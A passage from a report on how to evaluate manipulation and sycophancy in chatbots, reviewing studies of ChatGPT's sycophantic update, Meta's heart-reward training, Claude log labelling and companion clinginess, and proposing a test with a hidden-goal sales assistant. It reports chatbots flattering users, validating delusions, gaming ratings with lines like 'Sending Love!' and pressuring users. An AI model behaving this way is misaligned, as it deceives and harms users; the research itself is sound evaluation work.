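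A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before the update's launch. The update generally looked good in offline tests, which score a model without involving real users. In a small A/B test, where some users get the new version and OpenAI compares ratings and usage, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model for OpenAI said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

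Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in an A/B test preferred the responses from one version of ChatGPT and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that version was too eager to keep the conversation going. That eagerness could easily explain both results, so the behavior that bothered the team may have raised the usage figures and been treated as a success.

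The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the testers reported only vague unease, it is easier to understand why managers gave more weight to measured improvements in ratings and use.

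The A/B test was also a weaker check than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained this way is likely to do well in a test that counts those ratings, even if it has become worse in other ways. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The episode supports having trained testers talk with a model rather than relying on ordinary users' ratings. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a business idea sees one flattering answer, and the idea may in fact be good. The testers had no business at stake, knew OpenAI's written rules for the model's behavior, and could compare it with earlier versions. They could also ask follow-up questions, unlike someone reading a finished transcript.

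It is only one episode, though. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had the same feeling about updates that turned out to be harmless, and hindsight may make a vague remark seem more accurate than it was. The episode also doesn't show that reading transcripts would have failed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, while its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A reader or an LLM judge looking for flattery might well have found it.

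Ordinary users did complain once everyone had the update. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". That user was testing the model rather than seeking advice, and anyone who saw the exchange online judged it as an outside reader. The loudest critics may also have differed from the people in the A/B test.

OpenAI has since said that testers' concerns can block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback, but these volunteers may not be typical users either.

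### Who presses the button

Few users rate an assistant's messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart reaction that users of Meta's chatbot can give a message by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of messages get one. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI, and people often used them to end a chat warmly.

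The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would earn hearts, then used its predictions as one of the rewards in training a chatbot. In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained without that reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts. At the usual rate, a million prompts would bring about 1,000 hearts for the version trained without the reward and 1,280 for the other. The difference is far too large to be chance, but more than 99.8% of replies in both groups would have received no heart.

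Staff who read the replies noticed that the chatbot had become more "bubbly". Han and colleagues also found that a model trained too hard to earn hearts may end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Such lines earn hearts by imitating the moment when people tend to give them. Someone could spot this habit by reading a few dozen replies, but someone who saw only the ratings would have reason to think that users were happier.

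A rating can also change because different people press the button. Suppose a share p of users like a chatbot, and that a of those who like it and b of those who don't leave a rating. The share of ratings that are positive is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 60% of users like each of two versions of a chatbot. If 1% of the people who like the first version and 1% of those who don't leave a rating, 60% of its ratings are positive. If the second version is warmer, and this makes the people who like it twice as likely to leave a rating, 75% of its ratings are positive, although no more people like it. Randomly assigning users to the versions doesn't prevent this, because the chatbot affects who leaves a rating.

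Good behavior can also get low ratings. Han and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users tend not to react positively when a chatbot refuses a request. If Ruth's assistant had declined to recommend the annual plan until she had slept on it, she might not have thought to give it a high rating.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with loyalty. New users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people may return to a chatbot because of hooks like Jessie's rather than because they enjoy it.

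### Labelling 1.5 million conversations

Reviewing logs avoids the bias that arises when users choose whether to leave a rating, because a company can sample conversations at random. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for three ways a conversation could weaken someone's judgment. Claude might distort the person's view of reality, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions and actions that depend on their values.

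One language model screened out conversations with little relevance, leaving about 110,000. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe on all three problems. It also rated four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI and being in a crisis.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

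These labels cover a different problem from most of the tactics in this report, one that an assistant can cause without a hidden aim. Claude usually distorted reality by agreeing with people's existing beliefs, and seldom by inventing things. In severe cases, it wrote "CONFIRMED" in reply to claims of persecution. Many users asked for this validation and then built on it.

To check the model's ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model's rating matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is an easy standard to meet on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would miss it only when the person answered "severe".

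Fifty conversations are also too few to check such a low rate. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screening. If the model wrongly labeled 0.5% of the conversations that passed as severe, about half of its severe labels would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

To protect users' privacy, nobody read the 1.5 million conversations. The 50 used to check the model's labels came from users who had pressed a feedback button, so the check has the same selection bias as the ratings. A model that labels those 50 accurately may do worse on the rest. The researchers relied on a language model's summaries to learn what the flagged conversations contained. These summaries used illustrative quotes instead of users' exact words, and the researchers found that they were not always faithful to the conversations.

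### Approval at the time and regret later

Sharma and colleagues also applied their labels to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers saw the same pattern across subjects, so a tendency for people who ask about relationships to rate more generously than programmers doesn't fully explain it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left more of the judgment to them.

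They then looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of the original 1.5 million conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, often a conspiracy theory, and in some cases had acted on it by ending a relationship or moving house. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, and users who don't realize a belief is false can't report it as false. Among the rated conversations, these cases also received more approval than average.

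In another 0.018%, users seem to have acted against their own values. Typically they sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it. One summary gives their reactions as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These conversations got a thumbs-up much less often than average.

We can't conclude that ratings catch this second kind of harm, because the researchers identified it largely by users' expressions of regret and so mostly selected people who were already unhappy. Someone who sent the same message but regretted it a month later, without returning to that conversation, would count only as a case of potential harm, and might have given the conversation a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues note that both percentages are therefore probably too low.

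Trends in rated conversations can mislead too. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because Claude changed or because users became more willing to confide in it. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that as models improve, fewer people may complain about basic failures. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 complaints about bad code disappear, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though there are still only 50 worrying conversations.

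### Log labels beside survey answers

Researchers can learn more by surveying users whose conversations they also label. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, did this with users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Automated classifiers labelled more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Two of the 25 labels resemble the tactics in this report. "Demands" covers neediness and clinginess in the assistant's messages, and "expression of desire" includes the assistant telling users that it wants them to keep talking.

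The team received 4,076 survey responses, but could compare answers with labels for only about 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of loneliness, dependence and affection. This is some evidence that the labels reflect how people see the relationship. But someone who tells ChatGPT "you're a great friend" will trigger a label for affection and also say in the survey that they consider it a friend, so the result doesn't show that labels can reveal feelings people keep to themselves.

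The survey and the logs matched less well when the team compared very heavy users with a random group of voice users. The two groups gave broadly similar survey answers, but some labels, including the two above, were more than twice as common in the heavy users' logs. An evaluator with only the survey would have seen little difference in how ChatGPT treated these groups.

The survey results don't prove that heavy users overlooked the clinginess, because none of the 11 questions asked about it. The survey was also a voluntary pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so respondents may have differed from people who talked to ChatGPT by voice all day.

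Phang and colleagues also ran a four-week trial with the same MIT group. They assigned people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day by text, with a neutral voice or with an emotionally engaging voice. The results cover only the 981 of 2,539 recruits who completed the trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in more detail.

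An LLM classifier flagged 14.2% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3.2% of text messages. Yet people who used the engaging voice reported slightly less emotional dependence than those who used text, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale, after the researchers accounted for time spent. This advantage faded with heavier use.

Part of the explanation may be that a transcript is a poor record of a spoken conversation. Fang and colleagues suggest that voice mode may have cut people off before they finished a thought. A reader who sees half a sentence followed by a new question may think the assistant disregarded what the person wanted, when the software had only mistaken a pause for the end of a turn. Both measurements could also be right, since dependence and respect for boundaries are different things.

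Long conversations create another problem for log labels. In the trial, one flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 10% of harmless ten-message conversations and 63% of harmless hundred-message ones. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they will look worse even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. As a check, Phang and colleagues calculated the chance that a random sample of K messages would include a flagged one:

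1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages, m is the number flagged, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. For samples of ten (K = 10), one flagged message among 100 gives a score of 0.1, compared with 1 under the original method. With this correction, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern remained.

### Harm that builds up over weeks

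After four weeks, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day reported more loneliness and dependence and less contact with other people. Fang and colleagues had not assigned people to heavy or light use, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. But if ChatGPT contributed, a thumbs-up on the third day could not have shown it, and a reviewer might have found nothing wrong with any single conversation. The Claude analysis could also miss such gradual effects because it treated each conversation separately. Someone who asks for help with one small decision every evening could come to rely on Claude without any conversation being rated above "mild".

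Researchers can follow people over longer periods if users donate their logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on chats shared by 19 people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, for instance by making them delusional. The researchers reviewed all the transcripts by hand, which the companies' privacy rules had prevented in the larger studies. In separate interviews, many of the same people gave accounts that matched their logs.

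This project comes closest to combining a detailed reading of the logs with users' own reports of harm. But everyone who took part had already concluded that something had gone wrong. Users like those in the Claude analysis who still believed their conspiracy theories would have had no reason to volunteer. The researchers also had no similar logs from people who weren't harmed, so they can't say how often the same replies leave users unaffected.

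*DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into a test for newer chatbots. The test gives a chatbot part of a real conversation and checks whether its next reply shows any of 16 behaviors associated with such spirals. Current chatbots still show these behaviors. The original users never saw the new replies, so the test can't measure whether those replies would have affected them the same way.

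People may describe such an experience as wonderful while it is happening. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one of OpenAI's first warnings came in March 2025, when users wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about incredible conversations in which ChatGPT had understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages. OpenAI had the logs but was not yet searching them for signs of psychological distress. When it later analysed a sample, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people.

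## Designing an evaluation that uses both views

A company that reviews its logs seldom knows for certain which conversations were manipulative, and the users who rated those conversations answered a different question from the reviewers. An experiment can solve both problems. The evaluator decides which assistant has a hidden goal, asks the participant about the chat, and then asks paired readers the same questions about the same chat. None of the studies described so far did all of this, but most of the parts exist. For the language-course website that Ruth uses, the protocol might look like this:

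1. Build two versions of the assistant. One has a hidden goal of selling the annual plan, and the other has instructions only to help the customer.
2. Recruit adults who want to learn a language. Tell them that strangers will read their chats and that the researchers may mislead them about the study's purpose until it ends. Assign each person to a version at random.
3. Ask which plan they would choose and how good they think each one is, from 0 to 100, among some unrelated questions.
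4. Let them chat, and let them leave whenever they like.
5. Repeat the questions about the plans, then ask a few short questions about the assistant.
6. Explain the hidden goal, correct any false claims and offer to delete their data.
7. Give each transcript to three paired readers, who don't know which version produced it or which plan the participant chose.
8. Have another person check the assistant's factual claims against the price list and its instructions.
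9. Contact the participants again a few weeks later.

### Reasons for the design

The neutral chats are for measuring false alarms. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Akbulut and colleagues could measure these, because their experiments with people didn't include an honest assistant. The neutral assistant should also discuss the annual plan, and in some chats it should mention a real deadline. Otherwise a judge could do well by flagging every mention of the plan or every deadline.

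The questions shouldn't make it obvious that the study is about manipulation. Shen and colleagues began with distractor questions for this reason. After the chat, but before revealing the hidden goal, Smith and colleagues asked participants what they thought the assistant "was trying to achieve". This question has a right answer and doesn't hint that anything was wrong. Participants can then rate ordinary statements such as "The assistant was patient" and "The assistant pushed one plan". A direct question about manipulation should come last, so that it can't affect the other answers.

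Participants and readers need identically worded questions, because otherwise a difference in their answers may come from the wording. Both can judge the statement "The assistant tried to make the customer feel bad about waiting," but only Ruth can answer "I felt pressured." The evaluator can ask readers to predict her answer and score their answers as predictions. Readers should see a checklist of tactics only after they finish the shared questions, since Ruth had no checklist.

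A transcript may reveal the outcome, which readers shouldn't know, so Ruth should choose her plan on a separate page after the chat. If she still writes "fine, I'll take it" during the chat, the evaluator can show readers the messages one at a time and record their answers before they reach that line.

The factual check is separate because nobody can identify a false deadline from its wording alone. Participants may also be unable to check claims because of the study's rules. Akbulut and colleagues didn't let people leave the browser window, so that they couldn't look up the invented charities. Ruth at home could open another tab and look for the price, so false claims will probably work better in a study with this rule than in ordinary use.

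The later follow-up can show whether a change lasted and whether people regret their choice. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, suggest measuring such effects with an existing questionnaire, the Decision Regret Scale. But if the researchers explain the hidden goal on the day, the follow-up measures only what remains after the correction, and if they wait, people live with a false belief for weeks. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, reproduced by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, requires an explanation by the end of data collection, and preferably when the person's participation ends. Waiting might be acceptable if the person only has too high an opinion of an annual plan, but not if the assistant has advised them to stop seeing a friend.

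### Combining the two flags

Suppose the evaluator collects 100 manipulative and 100 neutral chats and, for now, counts only one reader's judgment of each chat. The results are invented to match the hit and false-alarm rates in the first section's example.

| Who flagged the chat | Manipulative chats | Neutral chats |
|---|---|---|
| Participant and reader | 20 | 2 |
| Participant only | 10 | 3 |
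| Reader only | 45 | 23 |
| Neither | 25 | 72 |

The evaluator can count a chat as flagged if either person flagged it, or only if both did. The last two columns of the table below show the share of flags that would be correct if half of all chats were manipulative, as in the experiment, and if only 1% were.

| Rule | Hits | False alarms | Flags correct at 50% | Flags correct at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
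| Participant's flag | 30% | 5% | 86% | 6% |
| Reader's flag | 65% | 25% | 72% | 3% |
| Either flag | 75% | 28% | 73% | 3% |
| Both flags | 20% | 2% | 91% | 9% |

Counting a flag from either the readers or the participants suits screening, where a false alarm only leads to a second look. Compared with using the readers alone, it raises the hit rate from 65% to 75% and the false-alarm rate from 25% to 28%. Some of that gain comes from flagging more chats. If the readers relaxed their threshold until their false-alarm rate was also 28%, signal detection theory predicts that their hit rate would be about 68%. The participants' flags therefore add closer to 7 points than 10.

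Even this gain depends on participants flagging manipulative chats that the readers miss. If the readers had also flagged all 30 of the manipulative chats that participants flagged, counting a flag from either group would still catch only 65%. The main reason to have both groups judge the same chats is to measure this overlap, which an evaluator can't do by surveying one set of users and having readers rate a different set of transcripts.

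Requiring both flags makes sense when accusing an assistant of manipulation, because it cuts false alarms to 2%. But it misses four fifths of the manipulative chats, so the absence of a double flag doesn't show that an assistant is innocent. If 1% of chats are manipulative, about nine in ten double flags will be wrong, so an accusation about a single chat also needs other evidence, such as the assistant's instructions or a deadline that proved false. The 2% rate is also uncertain, because it comes from two false alarms in 100 chats and its 95% confidence interval runs up to about 7%.

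The evidence that an assistant manipulates people can be stronger across many chats than in any single one. If the transcript reader and the person in the conversation both flag 20 of 100 chats with a company's assistant, but only 2 of 100 with an honest one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though nobody can be sure about any particular chat.

When only one person flags a chat, it matters whether that person is the participant or the reader. Participant-only flags were about three times as common in manipulative chats as in neutral ones (10 against 3), while reader-only flags were about twice as common (45 against 23). This difference is tentative because the comparison includes only three neutral chats, but it is a reason not to dismiss Ruth's complaint just because the reader saw nothing wrong.

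Using three readers per transcript makes the readers' verdict more accurate. If each has the rates above and they err independently, a majority vote would catch 72% of manipulative chats and raise false alarms on 16% of neutral ones. Real readers share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The evaluator should choose the voting rule before seeing the results, because treating a chat as manipulative when any one reader flags it would raise false alarms on 58% of neutral chats.

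### What a study costs

Wages for a study of this size are modest. Smith and colleagues paid $14 an hour for a half-hour session. At that rate, 200 participants would cost $1,400. If each of three readers needs ten minutes per transcript, the readings would take 100 hours and cost another $1,400. Platform fees, the follow-up and the researchers' time are extra, and the researchers' time could easily cost more than everything else.

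Planting the hidden goal saves a lot of money. If 1% of an assistant's ordinary chats were manipulative, an evaluator would need about 10,000 chats to find 100 manipulative ones, which would cost $70,000 in participants' wages alone.

One study doesn't cover every use of an assistant. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one subject didn't predict results in another, and that participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Those comparisons pooled the AI and card groups, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country change an answer or agree to donate. They are still a good reason to recruit participants in countries where the company has customers. Testing three subjects in three countries would raise the $2,800 wage bill to about $25,000.

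### Deceiving people fairly

In *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind advises researchers to avoid deception if they can, justify it if they can't, and give participants corrected information as soon as data collection is complete. McKee also advises them to get an independent ethics review and let people withdraw without losing pay for the time they spent. McKee used a language model to check papers with human participants from two major AI conferences, and found that only about 26% reported an independent review and 17.5% reported consent. Some of the other studies may have had both without reporting them.

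Researchers studying manipulation have a good reason to deceive participants, since telling Ruth the assistant's goal beforehand would change what the study measures. But she can still agree to be misled without knowing how. American federal rules, as published by the Social Security Administration, exempt some harmless behavioral studies from the usual requirements, but a study that deceives people qualifies only if they agree to the deception in advance.

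Whether an evaluation is harmless enough to be exempted depends on the tactic. In *Attachment B* (2017), an advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) discusses an example in which a researcher poses as a prospective date on a simulated dating app and rejects students. The students know that the researchers are withholding something, but the committee would not exempt the study, because it aims to provoke an emotional reaction and many students would feel ashamed or humiliated. By contrast, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that MIT's ethics committee exempted an experiment in which an AI gave people deceptive feedback about whether statements were true.

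An invented deadline for a language course looks more like the deceptive feedback, while an AI companion that begs a lonely person not to leave looks more like the dating app. A study that doesn't qualify for the exemption could still be approved, but an ethics board would have to examine it more closely, and the evaluator would probably have to use milder messages than some real companions send.

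A debriefing should also correct the specific falsehood a participant was told. Participants in the MIT experiment learned in the debriefing that some of the AI's feedback "was simply deceptive", but they couldn't tell from this which feedback to disregard. Ruth needs to hear that the price never went up at midnight. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed people with a video and written text, and used a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood.

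Even a careful debriefing can have side effects. Participants in the trial by Smith and colleagues trusted AI assistants in general less at the end than at the start, whether or not they had seen warning labels. This loss of trust may be healthy caution, or it may lead people to reject good advice from honest assistants.

### People the study leaves out

Researchers have good reasons to exclude children, people in a mental health crisis and others whom manipulation might hurt badly. But these may be the people an assistant manipulates most easily. Suppose an assistant harms 10% of a vulnerable group that makes up 5% of users, and 1% of everyone else. A study that excluded the vulnerable group would report a rate of 1%. The true rate would be 1.45%, and the study would have missed about a third of the people harmed.

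Evaluators could instead study vulnerable users without manipulating them. With suitable support, adults who already use an AI companion could reread their own chats, and both they and paired readers could answer the protocol's questions. The evaluator would lose random assignment and the answer key, but wouldn't expose anyone to new pressure.

Paid strangers can't represent long-term users either. They don't depend on the assistant, and they may stay in an unpleasant chat because they want to be paid. Smith and colleagues required at least seven messages and acknowledge that their design couldn't measure when people would choose to leave. This limitation matters most for engagement hooks. Step 4 lets people leave whenever they like, but this works only if the evaluator pays those who leave early the full amount.

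Some harm also builds up over weeks or months, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that current research platforms mostly support single sessions. The HHS committee's reading of the exemption also favors short studies, because it requires the whole intervention to fit into a few hours on one day. A one-day study could still qualify if it surveyed participants later, but a study in which people talked to a manipulative AI companion for a month would not.

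### Simulated users

A language model playing Ruth costs almost nothing, can hold thousands of conversations overnight and can't be hurt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simulation for situations that would be unethical to test on real people, such as young people's conversations with AI, but they note that researchers still need to establish how accurate the simulations are.

The main weakness of simulated users is that they don't react as people do, and in particular are too cooperative. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The simulators seldom showed realistic frustration, and when the service agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. They also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1, for example,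 overrated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the scale. The human participants were also playing a role, so real customers might differ from the simulators even more.

A simulated Ruth would therefore be a poor source for the participant's half of the protocol. If she ticks "The assistant was patient" after three guilt trips, her answer shows only how a language model fills in a form. Her replies also affect what the assistant does next, which may help explain why manipulation tactics are more common in simulated chats.

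Simulators are also unreliable at predicting whether someone will change their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models' judgments with statements from an online forum where people say whether a reply has changed their view. The two barely agreed, with kappas from 0.079 to 0.178.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) created a simulated counterpart for each of 391 British participants, who gave their opinions before and after reading three online comments. The simulated participants changed their opinions more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. When given a participant's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in predicting the final one, though their predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.82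 points on average on a five-point scale. All six failed when they had to generate the starting opinion from the person's age, personality and other traits.

Better instructions may not fix this. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. Even after the researchers told the model to be terse and showed it real messages, a classifier could easily tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. Newer models won't necessarily do better. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models didn't reliably simulate users more realistically.

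Simulated users are still useful for preparing studies with people. They can reveal that an assistant ignores its hidden goal, or help an evaluator choose which of twenty draft versions to test on people. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that once human experiments have linked a particular behavior to a measured effect, evaluators can test for the behavior without new participants. But researchers exclude some people from live studies, and for them there may be no such experiment to check the simulation against.
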